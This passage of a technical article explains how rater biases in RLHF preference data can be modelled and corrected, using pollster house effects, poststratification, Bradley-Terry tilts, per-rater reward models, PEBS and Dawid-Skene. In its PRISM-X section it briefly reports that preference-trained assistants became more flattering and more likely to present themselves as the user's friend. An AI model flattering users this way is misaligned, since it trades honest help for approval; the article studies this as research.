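Expert-checked items of this kind suit facts, mathematics and programming. Using them to correct other scores assumes that raters have the same bias on other items, much as Jackman assumed that each firm's house effect stayed constant during the campaign. That assumption can fail, because someone who rewards pointless length in a factual answer may have good reasons to prefer a longer reply to a question about grief. Experts can also share an error, which would make the reference point wrong.

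Later outcomes can help reveal errors that raters share when an answer has consequences. People can check whether a program works, whether a prediction came true, or whether advice fixed a broken boiler. Asking users to rate advice again after a month could expose a shared liking for flattery, if flattering advice pleased them at first and disappointed them later. But outcomes depend partly on luck and on how well the user carried out the advice. Users also see the outcome of only the answer they followed, so they can't compare it with what the rejected answer would have led to.

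If the question is what a population prefers, judgements from a representative sample are the closest equivalent to an election result. They are also available for matters of taste and value, where experts have no special authority. But they correct only for the make-up of the rater pool. If people in general enjoy flattery, a perfectly representative sample will too. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the developer wants to know what people like or what is good for them.

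Some questions have no reference point that would show which answer is right. In the earlier example about disciplining a pet, a vet can say which methods cause injury or fear, and a survey can measure how many people find them acceptable, but no later event will show whose values were correct. A statistical model can still estimate how raters differ on such a question, but it can't estimate how far the whole pool is from the truth unless someone first decides what counts as the truth.

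### Weighting the pool

When the shared error comes from who is in the pool, survey researchers have a standard remedy. In poststratification, they divide respondents into groups and give every member of a group the weight

w = P/S

where P is the group's share of the population and S is its share of the sample. Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to group A, which calls a certain answer offensive 30% of the time, and 20 belong to group B, which does so 60% of the time. The unweighted average is 36%. If the groups are equally large in the population, A's members get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B's a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is 45%, midway between the groups.

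Weighting makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on 20 people. A common formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 64, so the hundred weighted raters are about as informative as 64 raters from a balanced pool.

When there are many small groups, the weights become erratic. Multilevel regression and poststratification deals with this in two steps. A hierarchical model first estimates the average answer in every group, using partial pooling so that the estimate for a group with two members also draws on data from similar groups. The analyst then averages these estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population. Han and colleagues recommend adding this method to election forecasts because it uses information about the electorate that published poll totals don't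 contain.

Weighting works only if the analyst picks the right characteristics. Pew Research Center adjusted its surveys for party affiliation in 2024 and still underestimated Trump's support. *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* gives this as one reason Pew added past vote to its weights in June 2025. The analyst must also know the make-up of the target population, which can be hard when the target is the people who will turn out to vote, as the 2026 polls show. For raters, the target might be an assistant's users or a country's adults, and a developer has to choose one before calculating any weights.

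### PAIR, a test of weighting on labels

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied poststratification to training data in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) calculates a weight for each group of raters, multiplies all weights by a constant so that they are close to whole numbers, and rounds them. A label with a weight of 2 then appears twice in the training data. Developers don't have to collect new labels or change how they train the model.

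The researchers tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. For each tweet, they used twelve of the original yes-or-no judgements on whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech. The simulated population had equal numbers of two types of rater. If a share p of the original raters had called a tweet offensive, type A did so with probability p − β and type B with p + β, with both kept between 0 and 1. The researchers varied β from 0.05 to 0.30.

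Each value of β had four training sets. The representative set had six labels per tweet from each type of rater, A and B. Two unbalanced sets had three labels per tweet from B, with six from A in one set and nine in the other. The fourth set was made by applying PAIR to the set with six and three. PAIR gave weights of 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B, which were multiplied by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, so each label from B appeared twice.

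If half of the original raters called a tweet offensive and β is 0.30, type A raters call it offensive 20% of the time and type B raters 80%. The share of "offensive" labels should be 50% in the representative set, 40% and 35% in the unbalanced sets, and 50% in the PAIR set. But three of the PAIR set's twelve labels are copies, which add no new opinions, and the formula for effective sample size gives eight for that set.

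Eckman and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on each set and compared its predicted probabilities with the original share p on tweets it had not seen. For offensive language, the PAIR model's predictions were about as close to p as those of the model trained on representative data, whatever the value of β. The models trained on the unbalanced sets were further off, and their error grew with β. The four models did not differ strongly in F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy on yes-or-no predictions. A model can put a tweet at 60% instead of 75% and still give the right yes-or-no answer. Such differences matter more in RLHF, because training uses the size of the gap between scores.

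PAIR did not improve predictions for hate speech, and for middle values of β the model trained on representative data did worse than the others. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech in the data and the design of the simulation. It can happen because the simulated probabilities can't go below zero. If one in twelve original raters called a tweet hate speech and β is 0.20, type A's probability of doing so is 0 and type B's is 28%. A representative mix then averages 14%, while nine labels from A and three from B average 7%, which is closer to the original 8%. The limits at zero and one don't affect tweets where p was between 0.4 and 0.6, and PAIR improved predictions for both kinds of label on those tweets.

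The simulation's conditions favoured PAIR because the population's make-up was known exactly and raters differed systematically only by type, the characteristic used for weighting. Real raters may misreport their traits, and developers may have no population figures for the traits that matter. PAIR also changes only how much each group counts, so if both types label too many tweets offensive, the share labelled offensive will still be too high after adjustment.

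Eckman and colleagues note that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen characteristics are related to the labels. In PluriHarms, raters' recorded traits explained little of the variation in ratings, so matching the raters to a population on those traits would probably have barely changed the average ratings.

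## What remains of a house effect when a rater chooses between two answers

A rater who only picks the better of two answers gives no score from which to subtract a house effect. This doesn't matter for severity, because the comparison already removes it.

Suppose rater j would give answer a the score

q(a) + c(j)

where q(a) is the quality of the answer and c(j) is a constant the rater adds to every score. It is negative for a severe rater and positive for a lenient one. If the rater chooses by comparing two such scores, the choice depends on the difference:

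(q(1) + c(j)) − (q(2) + c(j)) = q(1) − q(2)

A rater's severity does not bias a choice between two answers, because it lowers both scores equally. Suppose one rater would score the answers 70 and 60, and another, who is 20 points more severe, would score them 50 and 40. Both see a gap of ten points. The Bradley-Terry model turns gaps into probabilities, so it predicts the same choices from both raters, and no number of comparisons will show which one is more severe.

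A polling firm that presses undecided voters to name a candidate is like a lenient rater. It reports higher shares for both candidates, but the margin between them stays the same if the extra voters split evenly. Forecasters worry about the house effects that raise one candidate's share at the other's expense. The equivalent in raters is a preference for one kind of answer over another, which remains when they compare two answers.

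Severity cancels only if the same rater judged both answers. Developers often turn ratings into pairs, and if they pair one rater's 60 for a good answer with a more lenient rater's 70 for a worse one, the worse answer wins. The rater must also be equally severe on both answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper on raters whose judgements shift while they work, explains that these shifts act like ordinary noise if they are independent across raters and over time and centre on a stable preference, but not if the whole pool's state is persistently shifted. Raters' choices don't change if tiredness makes them harsher on both answers in a pair, but they do if it makes them prefer whichever answer is quicker to read, and collecting more choices from tired people won't correct this.

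### Position, slope and tilt

Raters can still differ in three ways that affect their choices. They may favour the answer that comes first or second, whatever it contains. They may respond strongly or weakly to a given difference in quality, which is their slope. And they may have a tilt towards or away from some feature, such as length. If answer 1 is the one the rater sees first, the log-odds of choosing it are

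b(j) × [q(1) − q(2) + t(j) × (L(1) − L(2))] + p(j)

Here b(j) is rater j's slope, t(j) is the tilt, L(a) is the amount of the feature in answer a, and p(j) is the position term, which is positive for raters who favour the answer shown first. With a slope of 1 and no tilt or position preference, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar formula for AI judges, with terms for position, length and a judge's affinity for particular models. It includes severity among a judge's properties, but its formula for comparisons has no severity term.

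Suppose answer 1 is better by 0.5 and answer 2 is longer by one unit. A rater with a slope of 1 and no tilt has log-odds of 0.5 and picks answer 1 with probability 0.62. A rater with the same slope and a length tilt of 1 has log-odds of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and picks answer 1 with probability 0.38. Both raters give quality the same weight, but the second rater's preference for length outweighs the difference in quality.

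We couldn't tell from that one pair why the second rater tends to choose the worse answer. The table gives the probability that different raters pick the better answer in four kinds of pair. The difference in quality between the two answers is always 0.5. The slope is 1 and the other terms are zero unless the row lists other values.

| Rater | Better answer first, one unit shorter | Better answer first, equal length | Better answer first, one unit longer | Better answer second, equal length |
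| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tilt, any severity | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Slope 0.5 | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Length tilt 1 | 38% | 62% | 82% | 62% |
| Position term 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% | 38% |
| Slope −1 | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

A length tilt of 1 and a slope of −1 give the same figure in the first column, although a negative slope means the rater systematically prefers worse answers. To tell the two apart, a developer needs pairs in which the better answer is at least as long as the worse one. If good answers in a dataset are nearly always short, more comparisons of the same kind will hardly help.

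Position is the easiest of the three to deal with. If developers randomise the order, the better answer comes first about half the time, so they can estimate p(j) from how often each rater picks the first answer. Statisticians have known how to do this for decades, and *DIAL* (2026) traces order effects in Bradley-Terry models to 1977 work by Davidson and Beaver.

Randomising the order without including a position term in the model can make a rater look careless. Take a rater with a slope of 1 and a position term of 4. If one answer is better by 0.5, this rater picks it 98.9% of the time when it comes first and 2.9% of the time when it comes second, or 50.9% overall. A model without a position term would fit that 50.9% with a slope of about 0.07, making the rater seem barely able to tell good answers from bad. *OSCAR* (2026), which studies AI judges, reports nearly the same figure. When its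 model left out position, the estimated slope fell from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect rose from 0 to 4. With position included, the estimate stayed at 1.

Strong position preferences may be too rare among human raters to matter much. In data with randomised answer order, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people picked the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time. An even split across the pool could still hide some raters who favour the first answer and others who favour the second.

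Slopes have no natural unit, because doubling every answer's quality and every tilt while halving every slope leaves the predicted choices the same. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) proves that, in a model with one positive slope per AI judge, the data determine the scores only up to a constant and the slopes only up to a common scale. An analyst can set the average slope to 1 and compare raters with one another, but can't tell whether the whole pool is attentive or careless.

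### The average tilt becomes part of the reward

The previous section showed that scores can't separate a length preference shared by all raters from quality. The same is true of comparisons. Split each rater's tilt into the pool's average m and the rater's own deviation d(j), so that t(j) = m + d(j). The bracket in the formula then becomes

r(1) − r(2) + d(j) × (L(1) − L(2)), with r(a) = q(a) + m × L(a)

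The quality q and the average tilt m now appear only inside r, which a reward model learns from the comparisons. The data can determine r and the deviations d(j), but not how much of r is quality.

If half the raters have a length tilt of 0 and the other half have a tilt of 1, m is 0.5. In the earlier example, answer 1 is better by 0.5 and shorter by one unit, so r(1) − r(2) is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the reward model gives both answers the same score. The first group picks answer 1 in 62% of comparisons and the second group in 38%, which averages to 50%. The choices would be the same if the answers were equally good and the two groups had tilts of −0.5 and +0.5.

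*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that no set of comparisons can separate quality from a rater's tilt if each answer has its own unknown quality. Showing pairs in both orders, repeating them, or adding pairs of equal length doesn't help. In a numerical check with 32 unknowns, the comparisons determined only 30. The other two were the overall level of the scores and the division between quality and tilt. The proof no longer applies if the analyst knows that two answers are equally good, so comparing an answer with a copy padded with repetition is a useful test.

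Estimating the deviations is still worthwhile when different raters judge different prompts. In the example, answer 2 would have led by 0.5 if only raters with a tilt of 1 had judged the pair, and answer 1 would have led by 0.5 if only the others had. Correcting for each rater's deviation brings both results to zero, the pool's average view. Pollsters' house effects are used in the same way to correct a polling average when the mix of firms changes. If every rater judges a similar mix of prompts, the ordinary reward model is already close to the pool's average view, and the correction changes little.

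### Values enter as tilts

The feature L(a) can measure something other than length. In the example about disciplining a pet, it could be 1 for an answer that rejects all physical punishment and 0 for one that lists acceptable methods. A rater who thinks hitting animals is wrong would then have a positive tilt, and a rater who disagrees would have a negative one. The formula treats their disagreement the same way as a disagreement about bullet points. Setting both deviations to zero would predict the choice of someone with the pool's average moral views.

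Removing severity from ratings usually discards little of interest, although a rater's high average on harm ratings may be sincere. Comparisons already remove severity, so correcting each rater's bias mostly means adjusting tilt, which also includes the rater's values.

A rater's preference for longer or shorter replies may be partly a matter of values or taste. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 scored replies from 1,396 PRISM raters. They compared only AI replies to the same prompt that the same rater had scored, which cancelled out differences in severity between raters. Replies one standard deviation longer averaged 5.6 points higher out of 100. After adjusting for how widely each rater spread their scores, they estimated an average weight on length of 0.23, with a standard deviation between raters of 0.17. If those weights are normally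 distributed, about one rater in eleven prefers shorter replies.

These differences seem to reflect what people want. Raters who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. So did raters who had said it was important for an AI to reflect their values, which Chen and colleagues had not expected.

It is much easier to tell that raters differ than to tell how a particular rater differs. The raters in this study had a median of six conversations each. Chen and colleagues simulated data with the estimated amount of variation, split each rater's conversations in half, and estimated the rater's length weight from each half. The two estimates correlated at only 0.044. By the partial pooling formula, a model using all of a rater's conversations should keep only about 8% of the rater's observed deviation from the average.

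Personal weights therefore did little to predict which reply a rater would prefer. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly, and adding each rater's own weights lowered that by 0.02 percentage points. The personal weights did slightly improve predictions of the scores themselves. For ordering replies, the most useful personal information tested was what raters had written in their feedback, which added only 0.13 points. A more flexible shared model, which still used no information about individual raters, added 1.11 points.

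### Reward models with a term for each rater

Several reward models use information about who gave each judgement. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to summarise a few of a rater's comparisons as a set of numbers, which the reward model receives together with the answer. The network can learn that some raters like detail and others don't, without anyone naming such features in advance. The method ran into the problem of units described above. We can infer differences in reward from comparisons, but not their scale, so rewards for different raters came out on very different scales, which made it harder to train an assistant on them. The researchers added a step that keeps the rewards within bounds.

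LoRe, a 2025 method from Bose and colleagues, is closer to the formula with tilts. As *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes it, LoRe learns a few reward functions that all raters share and gives each rater their own weights on them. If one of these functions tracked length, a rater's weight on it would act as a length tilt. For a new rater, the developer only has to estimate the weights, which takes few comparisons.

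Other models focus on slope. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets the slope depend on the rater's context, so the same person may judge some questions better than others. The slope can also be negative, or it can be zero, which means the choices carry no information about quality.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater one slope, called trust. A rater with a negative slope still provides information, because the model can learn from the opposite of what they chose. But reversing the sign of every slope and of the whole reward function leaves all predictions unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine which version is right. The method assumes that reliable raters outnumber hostile ones. Training starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal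 weight for all raters, so the majority sets the initial direction. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time.

The tests used judgements of simulated robots' movements, where it can be sensible to assume that a rater is hostile. When raters judge AI answers, a model that has slopes but no tilts could treat someone who values detail as someone who prefers bad answers. In the table, the rater with a length tilt of 1 behaves like a rater with a slope of −1 whenever the better answer is one unit shorter. If most pairs were like that, the model would reverse this rater's choices and count a sincere preference for detail as evidence that people like short answers.

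*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rater-specific model on the people whose preferences it had learned. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to talk to four assistants without knowing which was which. One was a small Llama model with no further training. Another received a description of the participant in its instructions, and only some versions of it used the same Llama model. The other two were the same Llama model trained on PRISM preferences by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. One of these was trained on everyone's preferences pooled together, and the other also learned a set of numbers for each participant.

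When participants picked the best of four opening replies, they chose the individually trained assistant 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the original model 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%. After longer conversations, participants no longer clearly ranked one trained assistant first more often than the other, but they scored the individual version 1.5 points higher out of 100. Most of the benefit of training came from learning what PRISM participants liked in general.

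The experiment also suggests how an average tilt passes into an assistant. Each extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds that participants would choose it by 1.57, which is a tilt of 0.45 per hundred characters. The two trained assistants wrote opening replies averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model. At that rate, the extra 49 characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The pooled assistant's actual odds against the original were 1.31 to 1, so length could account for much of its advantage. Longer replies may also have been more useful, and the data can't separate the two effects. The individually trained assistant still had a clear advantage over the original after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

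Both trained assistants had also become more flattering and more likely to present themselves as a friend. Participants favored both traits even in comparisons that accounted for length. A rater-specific model does not remove these preferences, because it compares each participant with a pool of raters who share them.

### PEBS, a test of partial pooling on raters

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies the poll aggregators' method to raters almost unchanged. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, where "empirical Bayes" means that the method estimates from the data how much raters typically differ. It requires scores instead of choices and works in three steps.

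First, Raj trained a reward model, based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, on the pooled PRISM preferences. He then fitted a straight line for each rater,

score = b(j) × r(a) + c(j) + noise

where r(a) is the reward model's score for answer a. The offset c(j) captures severity or leniency, and the slope b(j) captures how many points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward. Finally, he pulled every rater's slope and offset towards the average, keeping a share T/(T + V) of each deviation, as in the formula for house effects. The reward model itself stays as it was.

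The estimated offsets had a standard deviation of about 10.8 points, and single scores varied around the fitted values by about 23.5. The share of a rater's offset kept after n scores is then roughly n/(n + 4.8), nearly identical to the n/(n + 5) that FiftyPlusOne uses for pollsters. This is about half after five scores and 91% after fifty.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters with at least six scores each, fitting the lines to part of each rater's scores and measuring the error on the rest.

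| Prediction of a rater's scores | Typical error, in points out of 100 | Change from one line for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model without adjustment | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | none |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| A separate line, with partial pooling | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from treating raters separately, and partial pooling adds a smaller gain. Almost all of the improvement comes from the offsets. Pooled offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and pooled slopes alone by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers. This gain requires knowing only that some people generally give higher scores than others.

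Those offsets are what cancels when a rater compares two answers. The share of pairs in which the method correctly predicted the preferred answer was 0.6834 with one line for all raters and 0.6834 with partial pooling. Raj's Proposition 1 explains why they had to be equal. If r(1) is greater than r(2) and b(j) is positive, then

b(j) × r(1) + c(j) > b(j) × r(2) + c(j)

so the correction never changes which of two answers a rater is predicted to prefer. The proposition requires every slope to remain positive after pooling. One of the 1,394 was slightly negative, but the measured accuracy was still the same.

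A rater's slope can change the predicted strength of a preference, which affects the loss used to train reward models. On Raj's held-out pairs, this loss fell by 5.7%. The loss on the typical pair barely changed, and a minority of raters accounted for the gain. Raj describes them as raters with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel in this loss too, so the improvement must have come from their slopes.

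### Where PEBS helped and where it failed

The improvement on PRISM shrank under stricter tests, to 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines to earlier scores and predicted later ones, and to 5.88% when he predicted whole conversations left out of the fitting. P-GenRM, a method that groups raters into learned types, achieved 8.13% in the latter test but needs extra computation each time it scores an answer. On PluriHarms, where all raters judged the same prompts, correcting both offsets and slopes with PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, but correcting only one of them made predictions worse.

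PEBS needs about five scores from a rater before it beats a single line shared by all raters. With around three scores, it does worse than no personal correction, so Raj recommends waiting until there are five. Partial pooling with exactly the right variances wouldn't do worse on average at any number of scores, so PEBS probably does worse at three because it has to estimate the variances. A separate line for each rater, without pooling, needs about twenty scores to break even.

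On MultiPref, a dataset in which raters mark their preference between two answers on a five-point scale, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.47%. A formula that had predicted the gains on four sets of ratings to within 0.2 percentage points predicted a 17.96% reduction. Raj attributes the failure to the scale, because five ordered categories don't follow the normal distributions that the method assumes. Another reason may be that a rater's severity cancels out when they compare two answers, since correcting severity produced most of the gain on PRISM.

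How well the method works also depends on the reward model. Raj tested this on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, by treating its five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, the correction reduced the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small was inconclusive. In the two failures, the reward model's predictions clustered around one or two values, which left little variation for fitting a slope. When Raj trained the same models on verbosity instead, the correction improved coherence predictions by about 42% for all four. These results concern scoring criteria, not people, and on PRISM and PluriHarms the correction helped with all three reward models Raj tried. They are still a reason to check the spread of a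 reward model's scores before fitting slopes to them.

Even on PRISM, 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1%) got worse predictions than they would have from a single line for everyone. Results varied most for raters with few scores, whom the method pulls hardest towards the average. If people from under-represented groups tend to give fewer scores, they will get more of these worse predictions, and Raj recommends checking for this. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on what the scores are for, which a later section covers.

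Raj also relabelled PRISM's preference pairs with the corrected rewards and trained new assistants on them. Accuracy on pairs from raters outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points with Llama-3-8B, in a single run, and by 12.9 points with Mistral-7B, averaged over seven runs. PEBS alone leaves this kind of accuracy unchanged, so the gains depend on relabelling and retraining, but they may have little to do with correcting raters. If both answers in a pair receive the same rater's correction, the relabelled winner is the answer that the uncorrected reward model already preferred. The gains could then come from replacing inconsistent human labels with the reward model's more consistent ones. Relabelling with the uncorrected rewards would test this.

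### What a low slope means

Raj finds that differences in slope among PRISM raters come mainly from the raters' values rather than from noise in their ratings, with a ratio of 15.6 to 1. A developer would therefore often be wrong to assume that a PRISM rater with a low slope, whose scores barely follow the reward model, is clicking at random and should get less weight.

The formula with tilts shows how values can end up in a slope. Suppose a rater's scores follow

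b(j) × [r(a) + d(j) × L(a)] + c(j)

but the analyst fits a line using only r(a). If answers get longer by k units on average for each extra unit of reward, the fitted slope is

b(j) × (1 + d(j) × k)

Suppose k = 0.5 and three raters are equally attentive, each with a true slope of 1. The rater with the pool's average taste for length gets a fitted slope of 1, while a rater whose tilt is one unit below average gets 0.5 and a rater whose tilt is one unit above gets 1.5. The rater who likes length least looks half as sensitive to quality as the typical rater, because the reward model's quality score already includes the pool's preference for length.

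The same would happen with political slant, caution or religious content. A reward model trained on all raters predicts those with common tastes better than those with unusual ones, so raters with unusual tastes get low slopes however carefully they read. Raj presents PEBS as a correction for how raters use the scale, separate from disagreements about content, but his finding implies that scale use and content disagreements overlap.

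The ratio doesn't prove that every stable difference in slope is a difference in values, because a rater who habitually scores everything between 40 and 60 also has a stable low slope. Six recorded traits, including age, education and politics, hardly help to tell the two cases apart, because the only clear link was between gender and the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Comparing the rater's choices on pairs that differ in one feature at a time would be more informative. A rater who only compresses the scale should still usually pick the answer the pool prefers, while one with different values should consistently depart from the pool on pairs where those values matter.

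## Dawid-Skene models: raters as more or less accurate reporters of one true label

A rater who often disagrees with the other raters may be careless or may want something different, and a low slope can't distinguish the two. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has one true label, so it treats any other label as an error. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody has the correct answers to check them against. With preference data, each item is a pair of answers and the true label identifies the better one.

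The model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each true label. A cautious rater who judges whether requests are harmful might have this one:

| True label | Rater says "harmful" | Rater says "harmless" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 95% | 5% |
| Harmless | 30% | 70% |

A perfect rater would have 100% in the top left and bottom right cells. If the two rows were identical, the rater's labels would carry no information about the true label, because the probability of each label would be the same whatever the truth was.

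### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If we knew the true labels, we could count each rater's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out the most probable labels. We know neither, so the model estimates them in turn:

1. Guess the true label of every item by majority vote.
2. Fill in each rater's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with the guesses, and count how common each true label is.
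3. Recompute the probability of each possible true label for every item, using the matrices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is t is proportional to

π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

where π(t) is the share of items with true label t, y₁ is the label that rater 1 gave, and C₁(t, y₁) is the probability, from that rater's matrix, of giving it when the truth is t. From the second round on, step 2 uses these probabilities as fractional counts. If an item has a 70% chance of being harmful, it counts as 0.7 of a harmful item and 0.3 of a harmless one.

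This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called slow but sure. No round makes the observed labels less probable under the model, but it can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

Suppose three raters judge 100 pairs. Their true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%, and their errors are independent. In a typical result, all three agree on 44 pairs, the first stands alone on 12, the second on 14 and the third on 30. If the model gives each rater a single accuracy and treats both labels as equally common, the estimates develop as follows:

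| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the majority | 88% | 86% | 70% |
| After one further round | 86% | 84% | 63% |
| When the numbers stop changing | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Scoring raters against the majority vote overstates the weakest rater's accuracy, because that rater's own vote counts toward the majority. The model's repeated rounds correct for this and estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key.

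They can do so because the model assumes that, given the true label, knowing one rater's error doesn't help predict another's. That is why step 3 can multiply the raters' probabilities. Suppose ten raters, each 60% accurate, all choose the same answer. If their errors are independent, that answer has a 98% chance of being right. If all ten took their opinion from the same article, they provide only as much evidence as one rater, and the probability should be 60%. Difficult items also break the assumption, because many raters tend to get them wrong together.

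### How much one vote counts

With two equally common labels and the same accuracy p on both, a rater's vote multiplies the odds of the chosen label by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has the weight

log(p/(1 − p))

Suppose a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 prefers answer A, while two raters with accuracies of 0.6 prefer B. The first vote has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have weights of 0.41 each. The difference is 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39 in favour of A, or odds of 4 to 1, so A is the better answer with probability 0.80 even though most of the raters preferred B.

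A rater who guesses has an accuracy of 0.5 and a weight of zero, so their votes don't affect the result. Below 0.5 the weight is negative. A rater with an accuracy of 0.3 has a weight of −0.85, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. This makes sense for someone who has misread the instructions and marks the worse answer.

As with signed slopes, the votes alone can't rule out the possibility that all the labels are reversed. Starting the fit from the majority vote usually leads to the solution that agrees with the majority.

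### How a consistent minority gets a negative weight

A rater can get a negative weight without making a mistake. Suppose ten raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers. All ten prefer the same answer in 30 pairs, but in the other 70, eight prefer the gentler answer and two prefer the blunter one. The two always record their preferences correctly, while the eight each misread an answer or click the wrong button once in ten judgements.

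The model infers labels that follow the eight raters, because their votes outnumber the others. It gives each of the eight an accuracy of about 90% and a weight of 2.20. The other two, who are the most careful raters in the pool, match the inferred labels only in the 30 uncontested pairs, so they each get an accuracy of 30% and a weight of −0.85. The negative weight means that the model counts their votes as evidence for the opposite label.

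The negative weight also harms the estimate even when all the raters agree. Suppose one rater from the larger group and both from the smaller group judge a new pair, and all three choose A. The model computes 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.50, and gives A a probability of 62%. Without the smaller group's two votes for A, the probability would be 90%.

If the two had differed from the rest on only 30 pairs, their accuracy would have been 70% and their weight 0.85. Their votes would have counted in the right direction, but less than half as much as anybody else's. In simulations in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), Dawid-Skene recovered a minority's answers less often as the groups disagreed on more items. *NUTMEG* therefore infers a separate label for each group.

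The model does not account for how closely the two raters agree. If they were each 30% accurate and made errors independently, they would agree on about 58 pairs in 100, but they agree on all 100. When supposedly bad raters make the same "errors", an analyst has reason to doubt that they are errors, though two people who misread the instructions in the same way would produce the same pattern.

### How a confusion matrix resembles a house effect

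The cautious rater in the first table leans towards "harmful", much as a polling firm may lean towards a party, and the model corrects for this. When this rater says "harmful", the odds that the request is harmful rise by a factor of 0.95/0.30, or about 3. When the rater says "harmless", the odds that it is harmless rise by a factor of 0.70/0.05, or 14. The rater's "harmless" is therefore stronger evidence than their "harmful", just as a forecaster learns more from a poll that is bad for the party its firm usually favours.

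With this matrix, the rater's excess of harmful labels depends on the share of requests that are truly harmful, so an analyst can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. If 20% of requests are harmful, this rater calls 43% of all requests harmful, an excess of 23 points. If 60% are harmful, the rater calls 69% harmful, an excess of nine points. In the model, this rater is also equally likely to call any harmless request harmful, whether it is about the weather or kitchen knives.

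The likeness is even weaker with pairwise comparisons. The labels are usually "first answer better" and "second answer better", so an asymmetric matrix shows a preference for a position. A preference for long answers doesn't create an asymmetry but makes the rater look less accurate in both rows, because in randomised data the longer answer comes first about half the time. An analyst could reveal this preference by relabelling the choices as "longer answer better" and "shorter answer better", but would have to suspect it beforehand.

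An adjusted poll is still a measurement of what that firm's respondents said. The Dawid-Skene model, by contrast, treats a rater's departures from the inferred label only as errors. These errors can help estimate what somebody else would have said, but the model has no way to represent the rater as right about their own preference.

### MACE and careless answers

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) simplified the model in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* to account for online workers who click quickly to earn more. In MACE, a rater tries on a given item with probability θ and gives the true label whenever they try. Otherwise the rater answers from habit regardless of the item, for example by usually picking the first option, and may still give the true label by chance.

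In tests on data with expert answers, MACE improved most over majority vote on 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, identifying 93% of the correct labels compared with 90%. Leaving out the 10% of these questions about which the model was least certain raised its accuracy to 95%. On questions about the order of events, MACE scored 94% and majority vote 93%. Both methods reached 99% on word meanings, because nearly all the raters were right.

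Hovy and colleagues improved their estimates of individual raters by adding a prior under which most people try either nearly always or hardly ever. On the word-meaning data, this raised the correlation between estimated trustworthiness and true accuracy from 0.44 to 0.90. They also warn against judging a dataset by how well its raters agree, since removing the rater who agrees least always raises agreement, until only one rater is left.

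MACE can't give a vote a negative weight, because it treats a careless rater's answers as unrelated to the truth rather than opposed to it. The two raters who preferred blunt replies would therefore lose their influence instead of having their votes reversed. The model would still wrongly describe them as people who answer without reading.

### Crowd-BT and reversed comparisons

Crowd-BT adds a rater's reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave rater j a probability η(j) of reporting the true preference and otherwise reporting its opposite. If D is the difference between the scores of A and B, and σ(D) is the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring A, then

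P(rater j chooses A) = η(j) × σ(D) + (1 − η(j)) × σ(−D)

At η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At η = 0.5 the rater's choices have no effect, and at η = 0 the model reverses every choice.

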